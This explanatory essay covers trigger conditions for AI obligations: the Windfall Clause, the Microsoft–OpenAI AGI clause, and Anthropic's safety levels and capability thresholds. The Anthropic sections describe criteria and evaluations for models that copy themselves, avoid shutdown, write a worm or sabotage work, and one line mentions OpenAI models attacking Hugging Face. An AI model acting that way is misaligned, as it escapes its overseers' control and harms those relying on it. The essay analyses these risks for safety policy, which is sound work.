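| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | Share of that slice owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
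| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

"The Windfall Clause" treats profits equal to 1% of gross world product as the point where a windfall begins, and reports that no company in history had reached it. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing. Only the oil company Saudi Aramco would have reached the second bracket.

In the main example in "The Windfall Clause", a company makes a $5 trillion profit from AI in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

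In an example closer to the present, with gross world product rounded to $120 trillion, a company with $200 billion of profit would owe 1% of the $80 billion above the first threshold, or $800 million. A company with $2 trillion of profit would owe about $171 billion.

### Why profit rather than AGI

O'Keefe and colleagues' reasons for choosing profit as the trigger also count against using AGI, though they do not discuss that alternative. They wanted a condition that many different people could check, because vague terms lead to expensive disputes and courts are less likely to enforce them. Accountants may disagree about a company's profit, but they have accounting rules to work from, and nobody has comparable rules for "most economically valuable work".

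A profit trigger also matches the concern behind the windfall clause more closely than an AGI trigger would. If AGI arrived but competition kept every developer's profits thin, there would be no windfall to share. If a narrow system earned its owner enormous profits, the owner would have to pay whether or not anyone called the system AGI.

"The Windfall Clause" measures profit as a share of the world economy rather than as a fixed sum, so that economic growth does not turn an extraordinary figure into a routine one. (OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used a fixed sum, $100 billion of profit, as a test of AGI.) The paper also considers using a company's stock market value, which managers can't easily push down without upsetting shareholders. But a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

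### Would the promise hold up in court?

Directors of American companies must act in the company's interest, so a shareholder might well sue over a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there give directors wide latitude over donations but expect the amounts to be reasonable, using as a guide the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of a company's taxable income. A company far enough into the 20% bracket would give more than that.

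"The Windfall Clause" argues that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing. It compares the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when one valuation put the company at $100 million. The options eventually earned him over $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running Facebook in 2005, but nobody could have known then that the options would earn so much.

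To estimate the cost, *The Windfall Clause* supposes that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. Discounting at 10% a year, it gets an expected present cost of about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. This estimate is a bit low because it multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion. The assumed 1% chance matters much more, since a 10% chance would make either figure ten times larger.

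The legal case for signing a windfall clause gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. *The Windfall Clause* acknowledges that signing could breach directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent. A company that waits until it expects those profits soon may no longer be able to promise to share them without legal risk.

O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether the promise would bind the company. If the recipients take on duties in return, such as setting up programmes to spend the money, the promise is an ordinary contract. If they don't, American courts often enforce promises to charities anyway, although California and New York require that somebody has acted on the promise. A shareholder could still ask a court to block the payment when it fell due. O'Keefe and colleagues think a Delaware court would refuse, because blocking the payment would hurt innocent recipients. Their arguments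 all rest on analogies with smaller gifts and company mergers, and they admit that a court might treat such a new kind of contract differently.

### Moving the profit, and harm that comes first

A signatory might try to avoid paying by booking its windfall in a subsidiary that never signed, so O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries. It might pay everything out as dividends before the windfall payment is due, but companies can legally pay dividends only from what is left after their debts, and a binding windfall obligation is a debt. It might sell its AI to a buyer that hasn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would lose out unless the buyer paid at least what the AI was worth to the seller. These are decent replies, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect that other loopholes remain.

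Deferral is harder to deal with. A company can report little profit for years because it spends everything on growth, without trying to evade anything. In *Our principles*, Altman described OpenAI as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". O'Keefe and colleagues point out that what a company owes rises smoothly with its profit, and that under their schedule it always keeps at least half of each extra dollar. That weakens the motive for hiding profit, but it makes no difference to a company that reinvests its profit to grow.

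Companies also owe much less under the schedule when profits are split among several of them. If three AI companies each earned profits equal to 0.9% of gross world product, together they would owe 0.024% of it. One company with the same combined profit would owe 0.349%, more than fourteen times as much, although workers might have lost just as many jobs in either case.

AI can also cause harm before any company earns a windfall. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face when no AI company was close to one. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause doesn't cover every case. They designed it for a narrow set of unlikely futures and want other policies for the rest.

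*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) presents a mathematical model of companies racing to build transformative AI. A company that must share the profits from winning has less reason to cut corners on safety. In the model, if companies sign a windfall clause before any of them has a clear lead, some versions of the clause can guarantee full safety and still raise every company's expected payoff. So the clause could in theory reduce harm years before any company had to pay. This result depends on companies believing that they will have to pay.

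That belief might be hard to sustain. A company with profits above 1% of the world's output would be one of the most powerful organisations on Earth, and it could try to outspend or intimidate anyone claiming the money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the recipients part-ownership of the company and access to any AI that might help the company in court.

Governments could tax the windfall instead. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a voluntary middle way in case taxes prove insufficient. O'Keefe and colleagues are happy for a good tax to replace it, but they note that a national tax mostly benefits citizens of the country that collects it, and the leading AI companies are in a handful of rich countries.

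### OpenAI's cap on investor returns

No major AI developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. The nearest thing was OpenAI's capped-profit design, adopted before the 2020 report came out, which limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times their investment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the cap was meant to share the benefits of AGI and to reduce the temptation to chase unlimited profit by releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

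Like the windfall clause, the cap depended on money and did not require anyone to decide whether AGI had been achieved. But it limited each investor's total return, whereas the windfall clause applies to the company's profit in a single year. The cap was also stricter once it applied, since an investor who reached it got nothing more, while the windfall clause never takes more than half of each additional dollar of profit. The amount investors could receive before reaching the cap grew with the amount they invested, so $1 billion invested in the first round could have earned $100 billion.

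OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring. Its non-profit now has an ordinary 26% stake, which Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. The non-profit can start spending that money sooner, and it gains even if OpenAI is only moderately successful. But in the extreme case the cap was meant for, other shareholders would keep most of the profit. Two months after the restructuring, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment, as Claims Journal reported. O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that companies would become less willing to promise to give away a windfall as the prospect of one became clearer.

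### Judgement or accounts

A trigger based on profits works for a promise to share a windfall, because a company cannot share a windfall before it has one, but it would come too late for a safety precaution. By the time an AI company's profits passed 1% of gross world product, its systems would already be doing a large part of the world's work, and any race to build them would be over. OpenAI's promise could in principle take effect two years before AGI, but only because it relies on a forecast, which OpenAI itself makes about its competitors.

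OpenAI could let someone else decide whether its promise has taken effect. When O'Keefe and colleagues considered which taxes should replace the windfall clause, they could not define a good enough tax in advance, so they suggested that an independent body judge later whether a tax qualified. OpenAI could likewise appoint an outside panel to estimate, every six months, each leading laboratory's chance of building AGI within two years, and promise to open talks with any rival that the panel put above 50% and ahead of OpenAI. The panel would still have to settle what AGI means and which rivals are safety-conscious.

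## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI promised Microsoft, its main backer, that an independent panel of experts would verify any announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI. The promise was part of a contract about money and licences, and the arrangement lasted about six months. The clause behind it dated from 2019 and is the best-documented case of large sums and legal rights depending on AGI.

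### The 2019 licence

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) said it needed money for computing power but didn't want to build products. Instead, it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft could therefore use technology that OpenAI developed before reaching AGI, but not AGI itself.

The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it runs to 36 pages and defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does, except that it refers to "a highly autonomous system" where the charter has the plural "systems". The difference could matter legally, because ten specialised programs that together outperformed people at most paid work might meet the charter's wording, but none of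 them would meet the contract's on its own.

OpenAI's public announcement described a much more capable system, one that masters more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert, and combines the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. A system could outperform people at most paid work and still fall far short of that. The announcement had no legal force, but it shows how loosely OpenAI was using the term "AGI" when it signed.

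According to OpenAI's own account of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), its board determines when the company has attained AGI, and the resulting system falls outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. This was probably an easy concession for Microsoft in 2019, as Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests, but it became less easy as the models improved.

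### Who gained from a declaration

Microsoft eventually committed $13 billion to OpenAI. According to GeekWire, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the Musk trial that the company had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". Another executive put Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres, at more than $100 billion by June 2026. Under the original terms, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from the next generation of models by declaring them AGI.

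OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI. It was sending Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters, and a declaration would have essentially ended those payments. It would also have let OpenAI offer its best models through Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft stood to lose roughly what OpenAI gained, so it was better off with a late declaration or none.

The two chief executives' public views of AGI matched their companies' interests, so neither man was a neutral source, though both may have meant what they said. Sam Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hardly noticed. Nadella dismissed AGI milestones as "senseless benchmark hacking" and wanted to see the world economy growing at 10% instead.

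OpenAI also had good reasons not to declare AGI. It depended on Microsoft for computing power, and Microsoft would very likely have challenged a declaration in court. The clause was more useful as a threat. Siegler describes it as giving OpenAI power over Microsoft, and The Decoder, an AI news site, calls it a major sticking point in the 2025 negotiations. A clause like this can shift a lot of money in a negotiation even if nobody decides whether a particular model is AGI.

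Microsoft, which had the most to lose from a declaration of AGI, also had some influence over who sat on the board that would make it. After the directors briefly removed Altman in 2023, he and others at OpenAI asked Nadella about possible new directors. Nadella testified that he objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that he suggested a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. He pointed out that OpenAI could have ignored him.

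### The $100 billion test

In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement with a financial test of AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion. The Information, a technology news site, reported the test in December 2024, and Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as an addition to the requirement that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

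The test addressed the conflict of interest. Microsoft's worst case was losing access to OpenAI's technology before it had earned its return. If OpenAI could not declare AGI until its systems could earn enough to pay investors everything they were owed, a declaration would hurt Microsoft much less. Most of the $100 billion was presumably Microsoft's, since a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion, according to GeekWire.

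But a system can be able to generate a profit before it has generated one. OpenAI could have argued that a new model was able to earn $100 billion over twenty years, given enough chips and customers. Microsoft could have refused to accept this until the profits arrived. The published accounts of the test mention no time period or method of estimation, so the companies may have replaced an argument about intelligence with one about a business forecast. That forecast would also have depended on competition, since a price war can wipe out the profits of even a very capable system.

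OpenAI's target may have risen each year. A footnote in the memo to Microsoft's board showed a 20% annual increase in the return from 2025, which could take it from $92 billion to about $191 billion after four increases. None of the published accounts establishes whether the AGI test rose with investors' maximum returns. If it did, the target would have been growing by 20% a year at a time when OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

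The Information's reporting also raised doubts about how much Microsoft would have lost if OpenAI had reached AGI. One of its sources said that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public statement that the licences excluded AGI. The companies had not disclosed the 2023 agreement, so outsiders could not tell which account was right.

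### The October 2025 agreement

The companies renegotiated again when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, as The Decoder noted, but the new agreement still relied on it. If OpenAI declared AGI, the independent panel would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI (2025) also listed what would happen to each of the main rights and payments:

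| Effect of AGI | Right or payment | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ended at AGI | Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to host OpenAI's API (the connection through which other companies' software uses the models) | Until AGI |
| Ended at verified AGI | The share of revenue that OpenAI paid Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer period than before |
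| Ended at verified AGI or a fixed date, whichever came first | Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods, and to models meant only for research or internal use | Until verification or through 2030 |
| Survived AGI | Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" |
| Survived AGI | Microsoft's rights to model architecture, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the code for running and fine-tuning models | Kept separate from the research rights, so not subject to their cut-off |
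| Survived AGI | Microsoft's stake of about 27%, and OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | No AGI condition announced |

The agreement reversed the main point of the 2019 licence, which had excluded only AGI. Microsoft could now use AGI until 2032. The terms that still depended on AGI were mostly exclusivity, research access and the revenue share.

The research category could have mattered a lot because it included models that OpenAI kept for its own use. A developer may use its most capable system internally for months before releasing it to customers. If the panel had reached a verdict before the end of 2030, Microsoft would have lost its research rights to such systems. It is hard to say how much access Microsoft would have lost, because it had separate rights to weights and architecture.

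Fixed dates lowered the stakes of some of these disputes. If the panel had verified AGI in mid-2029, Microsoft would have lost its research rights about eighteen months early. A verdict in 2031 would not have affected those rights, because they would already have expired. The stakes shrank each year, which gave both sides less reason to fight over the definition.

The revenue share had no such date. Under the announced terms, OpenAI would keep paying until the panel verified AGI, even if that took decades. The panel's verdict therefore mattered most for the revenue share, which was the easiest payment to count and probably the one most worth suing over.

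OpenAI's announcement was also inconsistent about which event counted. The revenue share lasted until the panel "verifies" AGI, while exclusivity lasted "until" AGI. A third term depended on OpenAI's declaration alone. The new agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself, which it previously could not do before 2030. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so, it had to keep its models under certain limits on computing power until AGI was "declared". Read literally, OpenAI would have freed a competitor from those limits by declaring AGI, even if the panel later rejected the declaration. That would have given OpenAI some reason to delay declaring AGI. The full agreement may have been clearer.

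### What was public about the panel

Microsoft and OpenAI had not named the panel's members, given its criteria or explained what AGI meant, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. The Decoder understood that both companies would appoint the panel, while Alex Heath, writing in Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, understood that OpenAI would choose it. A panel chosen by one company would have had far less authority with the other.

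OpenAI's announcement didn't give a standard of proof, and "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt" could easily lead to opposite verdicts on the same model. It also didn't specify what evidence the panel would see. Experts who could run their own tests on an unreleased model would be in a much stronger position than experts who could only read OpenAI's results. The announcement set no deadline for a verdict and didn't mention an appeal. These gaps support Heath's view that the arrangement looked likely to lead to a nasty lawsuit.

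On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investment from Amazon and others, Microsoft published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same". Neither company had published the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the panel would use the 2019 wording, the $100 billion test or something newer.

The same statement confirmed that the revenue share was unchanged, months after Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that "we built AGI". His remark was evidently not enough to stop the payments, and the conditions that would have stopped them remained private.

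The panel could review a declaration once OpenAI had made one, but the announced terms gave neither Microsoft nor the panel a way to begin a review if OpenAI hadn't declared AGI. This was reasonable because OpenAI was the party that wanted to declare AGI, and the panel was there to stop it from doing so too soon.

### Why the companies switched to dates

On 27 April 2026 the companies replaced the revenue provision. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, with payments subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but the licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft also stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI.

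The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) drew the same conclusion. In May, GeekWire reported as fact that the companies had removed the clause.

The companies said they wanted to simplify the partnership, and they emphasised flexibility, certainty and predictability. They didn't explain what was wrong with the panel or say whether they had ever chosen its members.

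Commentators mostly looked to Amazon for an explanation. *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50B Amazon deal* recounts that Amazon's planned investment of up to $50 billion came with conditions, including exclusive hosting of some OpenAI technology. Microsoft disputed that exclusivity on the day of the announcement, and in March the Financial Times reported that it was considering legal action. The title of the account by Holmes and Muppidi, in *How Nadella and Altman Averted a Legal War Over AWS*, credits the two chief executives with heading off that fight. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business.)

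Heath concluded that computing power from Amazon and others was worth more to OpenAI than the right to declare AGI. Siegler likewise thought that Microsoft had accepted looser terms because OpenAI gave up the clause. The timing fits this reading, but it is an inference, since the companies described the deal in their announcement as a simplification rather than a trade.

Another reason may be that the April terms made the payments easier for both companies to forecast. Under the October terms, Microsoft's revenue share could have ended in 2027 if the panel verified AGI that year, or still been running in 2050 if it never did. The April terms removed both possibilities. The Information put the new cap at $38 billion, as GeekWire noted. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue, and it would stop paying after 2030 in any case.

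OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Reuters had pointed out how much ending the payments would change its finances. Investors would have had trouble valuing a company that might keep an extra fifth of its revenue, depending on whether an undisclosed panel decided it had achieved AGI under an undisclosed definition.

AGI may still be a condition in some of OpenAI's contracts. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that part of Amazon's investment could depend on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop at AGI, because he expected AGI soon. The two reports are compatible, since achieving AGI would release Amazon's money rather than cut it off. But such a condition would again give OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early. Microsoft's revenue share no longer depended on AGI by the time OpenAI's president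 spoke of an "AGI era" that September.

### What carries over to safety triggers

Verified AGI would have changed who could sell OpenAI's models and who got the revenue, but the clause never required anyone to test a model more carefully or delay its release. The nearest thing to a safety measure was the undefined "appropriate safety guardrails" on Microsoft's use of later models. One could defend the 2019 version as a kind of safeguard, because it would have left AGI under the control of a non-profit board instead of a commercial partner. The October 2025 agreement largely removed that protection.

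A safety trigger would also reverse OpenAI's incentives. If declaring AGI meant pausing training or paying for expensive security, OpenAI would benefit from declaring late, and a panel that could act only after that declaration might never meet. A safety trigger would need to let someone else, such as a regulator or the panel itself, start the review, and give the reviewers access to models before release.

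Microsoft could also protect its own interests. It had billions of dollars at stake, good lawyers and inside knowledge of OpenAI's technology. A secret definition can work between two companies that both know it. The people whom a safety trigger should protect mostly have none of Microsoft's advantages, and they can't enforce a definition they can't read, so a public duty with a secret definition would depend on the developer's goodwill.

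The switch to dates transfers less well to safety rules. A date is fine when the only question is how to divide revenue, because the companies can negotiate a price for the uncertainty. A safety duty needs lead time, and a 2030 deadline would be too late for a model that can cause serious harm in 2027. A date could still work as a backstop, as it did for Microsoft's research rights. For example, a developer might have to strengthen its security as soon as a panel found that a model had reached some level of ability, or by the end of 2028 if the panel had not ruled by then. The developer would gain much less from delaying the ruling, but it might sometimes have to pay for security before it was needed.

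Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, an older kind of contract that insurers use to pass the risk of hurricanes and other disasters to investors. Early versions were vague, and a dispute after a 2008 hurricane led to a five-year legal fight. The market has since moved towards conditions that are easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a specified location. There is no obvious equivalent measure for AGI.

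The other comparison is with biotech mergers, where the buyer often pays more if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. Approval takes expert judgement, just as verifying AGI would. But the agency would make that judgement even without a merger, and neither company picks the reviewers. OpenAI's panel would have existed only to settle a question in one contract, under rules that Microsoft and OpenAI had written.

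## Anthropic's ASL-4 and ASL-5: general levels replaced by specific thresholds

If a trigger requires costly safeguards, the developer has a reason to delay declaring that it has been met. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), published in September 2023, adopted a trigger of this kind and made the company responsible for judging when it was met. The policy set out numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its safeguards fell short of what its models required. The policy defined the levels up to ASL-3 and only outlined the higher ones. After several revisions, Anthropic has dropped ASL-4 without settling what that level required, and it never defined ASL-5.

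### Levels borrowed from biology

Anthropic modelled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. Those range from little more than a lab coat and a sink for growing harmless bacteria to air-supplied suits and sealed rooms for studying Ebola.

Anthropic pointed out a gap in the analogy with biosafety levels. Biologists can assign Ebola to the top level because it exists and they have studied it, but nobody had yet built the systems that the higher ASLs were for. Anthropic called this "building the airplane while flying it". A single number also describes a virus better than it describes an AI model, because a virus is dangerous in more or less one way. A model can be dangerous as an adviser to terrorists, as a hacker or as a system that escapes its owner's control, and it may become good at one of these long before the others.

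ASL-1 covered systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous ability, and Anthropic placed Claude 2 at this level. The level mostly required things the company already did, such as training models to refuse harmful requests.

A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of copying itself and surviving without human help. A catastrophe meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had draft tests for the second condition, using tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. One task was to write a worm, a program that spreads by itself, for a network of badly protected machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it reached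 the threshold if it passed half the tasks. The threshold was deliberately cautious, since a model could reach it while failing about 95% of its attempts.

At ASL-3, Anthropic promised enough security that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal a model and even a state would find stealing it expensive. Before release, world-class experts would have to try for dozens of hours to get seriously dangerous help out of the model, and fail. These requirements applied to the whole model, whichever of the two abilities had brought it to ASL-3.

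Anthropic used general ability to decide when to run its tests. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months. It also aimed to set the warning threshold early enough that a model would need six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model just below the threshold at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still not be dangerous. Few other developers have included such an explicit calculation of lead time in their promises.

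### ASL-4 and ASL-5 in outline

Anthropic offered only "an early guess" about ASL-4. Such a system would be "more capable than the best humans in some key areas of concern", though not across the board. It would meet one or more of three conditions:

- AI models had become "the primary source of national security risk in a major area", such as cyberattack.
- The model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely, unless people made a focused effort to stop it.
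- Its weights would give a massive boost to a malicious AI programme.

No tests for these conditions existed, and the national security condition would have been a poor trigger even with a test. Anthropic explained that by the time it was met, security professionals discussing cybersecurity would be talking mainly about attacks that used AI. The trigger would therefore come after the attacks had begun.

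Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-5 or higher levels in the policy, but noted that a system might rank above ASL-4 if it could survive concerted human resistance in the long term or "entirely automate scientific research". A system that could do all of science would meet many people's definition of AGI, so the top of the scale was close to a general-capability milestone.

Anthropic had left the higher levels undefined, but it promised to define ASL-4 and its warning tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model, to do the same for ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model, and so on. This was a reasonable way to avoid guessing years ahead, but it meant the company would write each definition shortly before that definition could cost it money.

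### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped using the levels to classify models. An ASL became a set of safeguards, and a separate list of "capability thresholds" determined when a model needed them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had two thresholds. A model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons would need ASL-3 protection against both misuse and theft. A model that could automate AI research would need at least the ASL-3 protection against theft, but not necessarily the protection against misuse. One model could therefore need different levels for different dangers. Anthropic also listed cyberattacks as a danger to watch, but set no threshold for them.

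According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company made the change to match safeguards to "specific capabilities, rather than broad model categories". In 2023 it had made self-copying a trigger so that it would have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were. It came to believe that the early signs of this ability it had described did not justify ASL-3, so they became a checkpoint that would only prompt more tests. It also dropped tests fixed in advance because they could miss new risks or be triggered too early.

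Anthropic took on a burden of proof instead of using fixed tests. It would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This is a good rule for a trigger because uncertainty leads to more protection. How well it works depends on what the company accepts as proof.

Other changes loosened the policy. Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had missed the three-month deadline by three days and that its tests in one field were never designed to establish the buffer. It said it could not yet predict such buffers with confidence, although its 2023 calculation had relied on one.

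A model would cross the AI research threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first condition narrows a familiar general milestone, an AI that can replace a remote employee, to one job at one company. That makes it much easier to judge, at least for Anthropic, which knows what its junior researchers do, though outsiders mostly don't. The job also changes as AI takes over parts of it, so an entry-level researcher in 2026 may do work that a senior one did in 2024.

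### The promise to define the next level

The March 2025 version of Anthropic's policy split the AI research threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could replace an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate AI development. Anthropic also added CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. The threshold numbers no longer matched the safety levels, since AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security.

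In the same update, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before its models reached the one below. It explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to review the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The explanation is right, because models need not gain the ability to help a state build weapons at the same time as the ability to speed up AI research. A single ASL-4 covering both would have been artificial.

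It is harder to say whether Anthropic kept the promise before dropping it. It first activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. By then it had named two thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, and had described the capabilities in a sentence or two each. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from the same month, left most of the content of those safeguards to "a future update".

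### What the levels do now

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite, in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still the latest in November.

In version 3.4, Anthropic uses the numbered levels only to describe safeguards it already has. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. It does not define ASL-4 or ASL-5 safeguards for future models, because it found that listing specific controls in advance was "overly rigid". Instead, a developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a strong argument that the risk is low.

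There are now four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for helping amateurs with known types and one for replacing the rare experts needed to invent new ones. Another covers AI systems that could sabotage important work, and it depends partly on how people use a system. A model can cross it with no new ability if staff rely on it more and give it access to more sensitive systems. That is a sensible way to write a trigger for a diffuse risk such as loss of control. The last threshold covers automated research, and it has changed the most:

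| Version | What would cross the AI research threshold | What Anthropic said should follow |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replacing an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | At least ASL-3 security |
| May 2025: AI R&D-4 | Replacing an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable |
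| May 2025: AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speeding up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states, and probably a written case |
| July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, extensive logging of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour and outside review |

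Under the policy, the pace of progress has doubled when one year brings as much progress as two normal years. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year would then need an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) to count as double the normal pace. The policy also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the speed-up, rather than extra staff or chips, and that the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

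Anthropic's threshold for a specific field thus depends on how fast general capability is rising. Anthropic intends it partly as a proxy, since faster AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. But it has the same measurement problems as a general milestone. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and in July it had to clarify that progress at a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

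The consequences of reaching a threshold changed even more than the definitions. Until 2026, Anthropic promised safeguards whatever its competitors did. Now it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. The recommendations include security strong enough to resist the best-resourced attackers, which AI R&D-5 would have required. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model for safety only in limited cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind or that all its leading competitors have strong safeguards.

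### When the tests stopped settling the question

Once a model passes the easy tests, they can no longer be used to rule out that it has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic reached this point in its weapons testing with Claude Opus 4, and it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them.

Anthropic reached the same point on AI research by February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which is roughly what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. This was a decent response to the uncertainty. Two weeks later Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, and the current policy has no threshold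 for replacing an entry-level researcher.

The outside evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research that winter. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. METR based its own conclusion partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, too late to inform the decision to release it. This evidence included the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

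According to *Overview*, hugobowne's summary of the safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic decided in April that the model had not crossed the automated research threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. An index of general capability showed progress speeding up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the change was taken to start. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers. Its decision therefore depended on a judgement about the cause, which the index could not identify.

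In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers. The company concluded that a different model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* noted that this finding depended on tests that need a lot of human labour. Such tests are probably more informative than multiple-choice questions, but a company that releases models every few months will struggle to repeat them each time.

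By August, Anthropic's most concrete tests of research tasks had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered improvements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), as Webull summarised it, still concluded that the company's research was not moving twice as fast as it would without AI, though with lower confidence. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR saw the unredacted version and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied an acceleration of 1.97. Measurements of AI progress are not precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

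METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

### A threshold met by forecast

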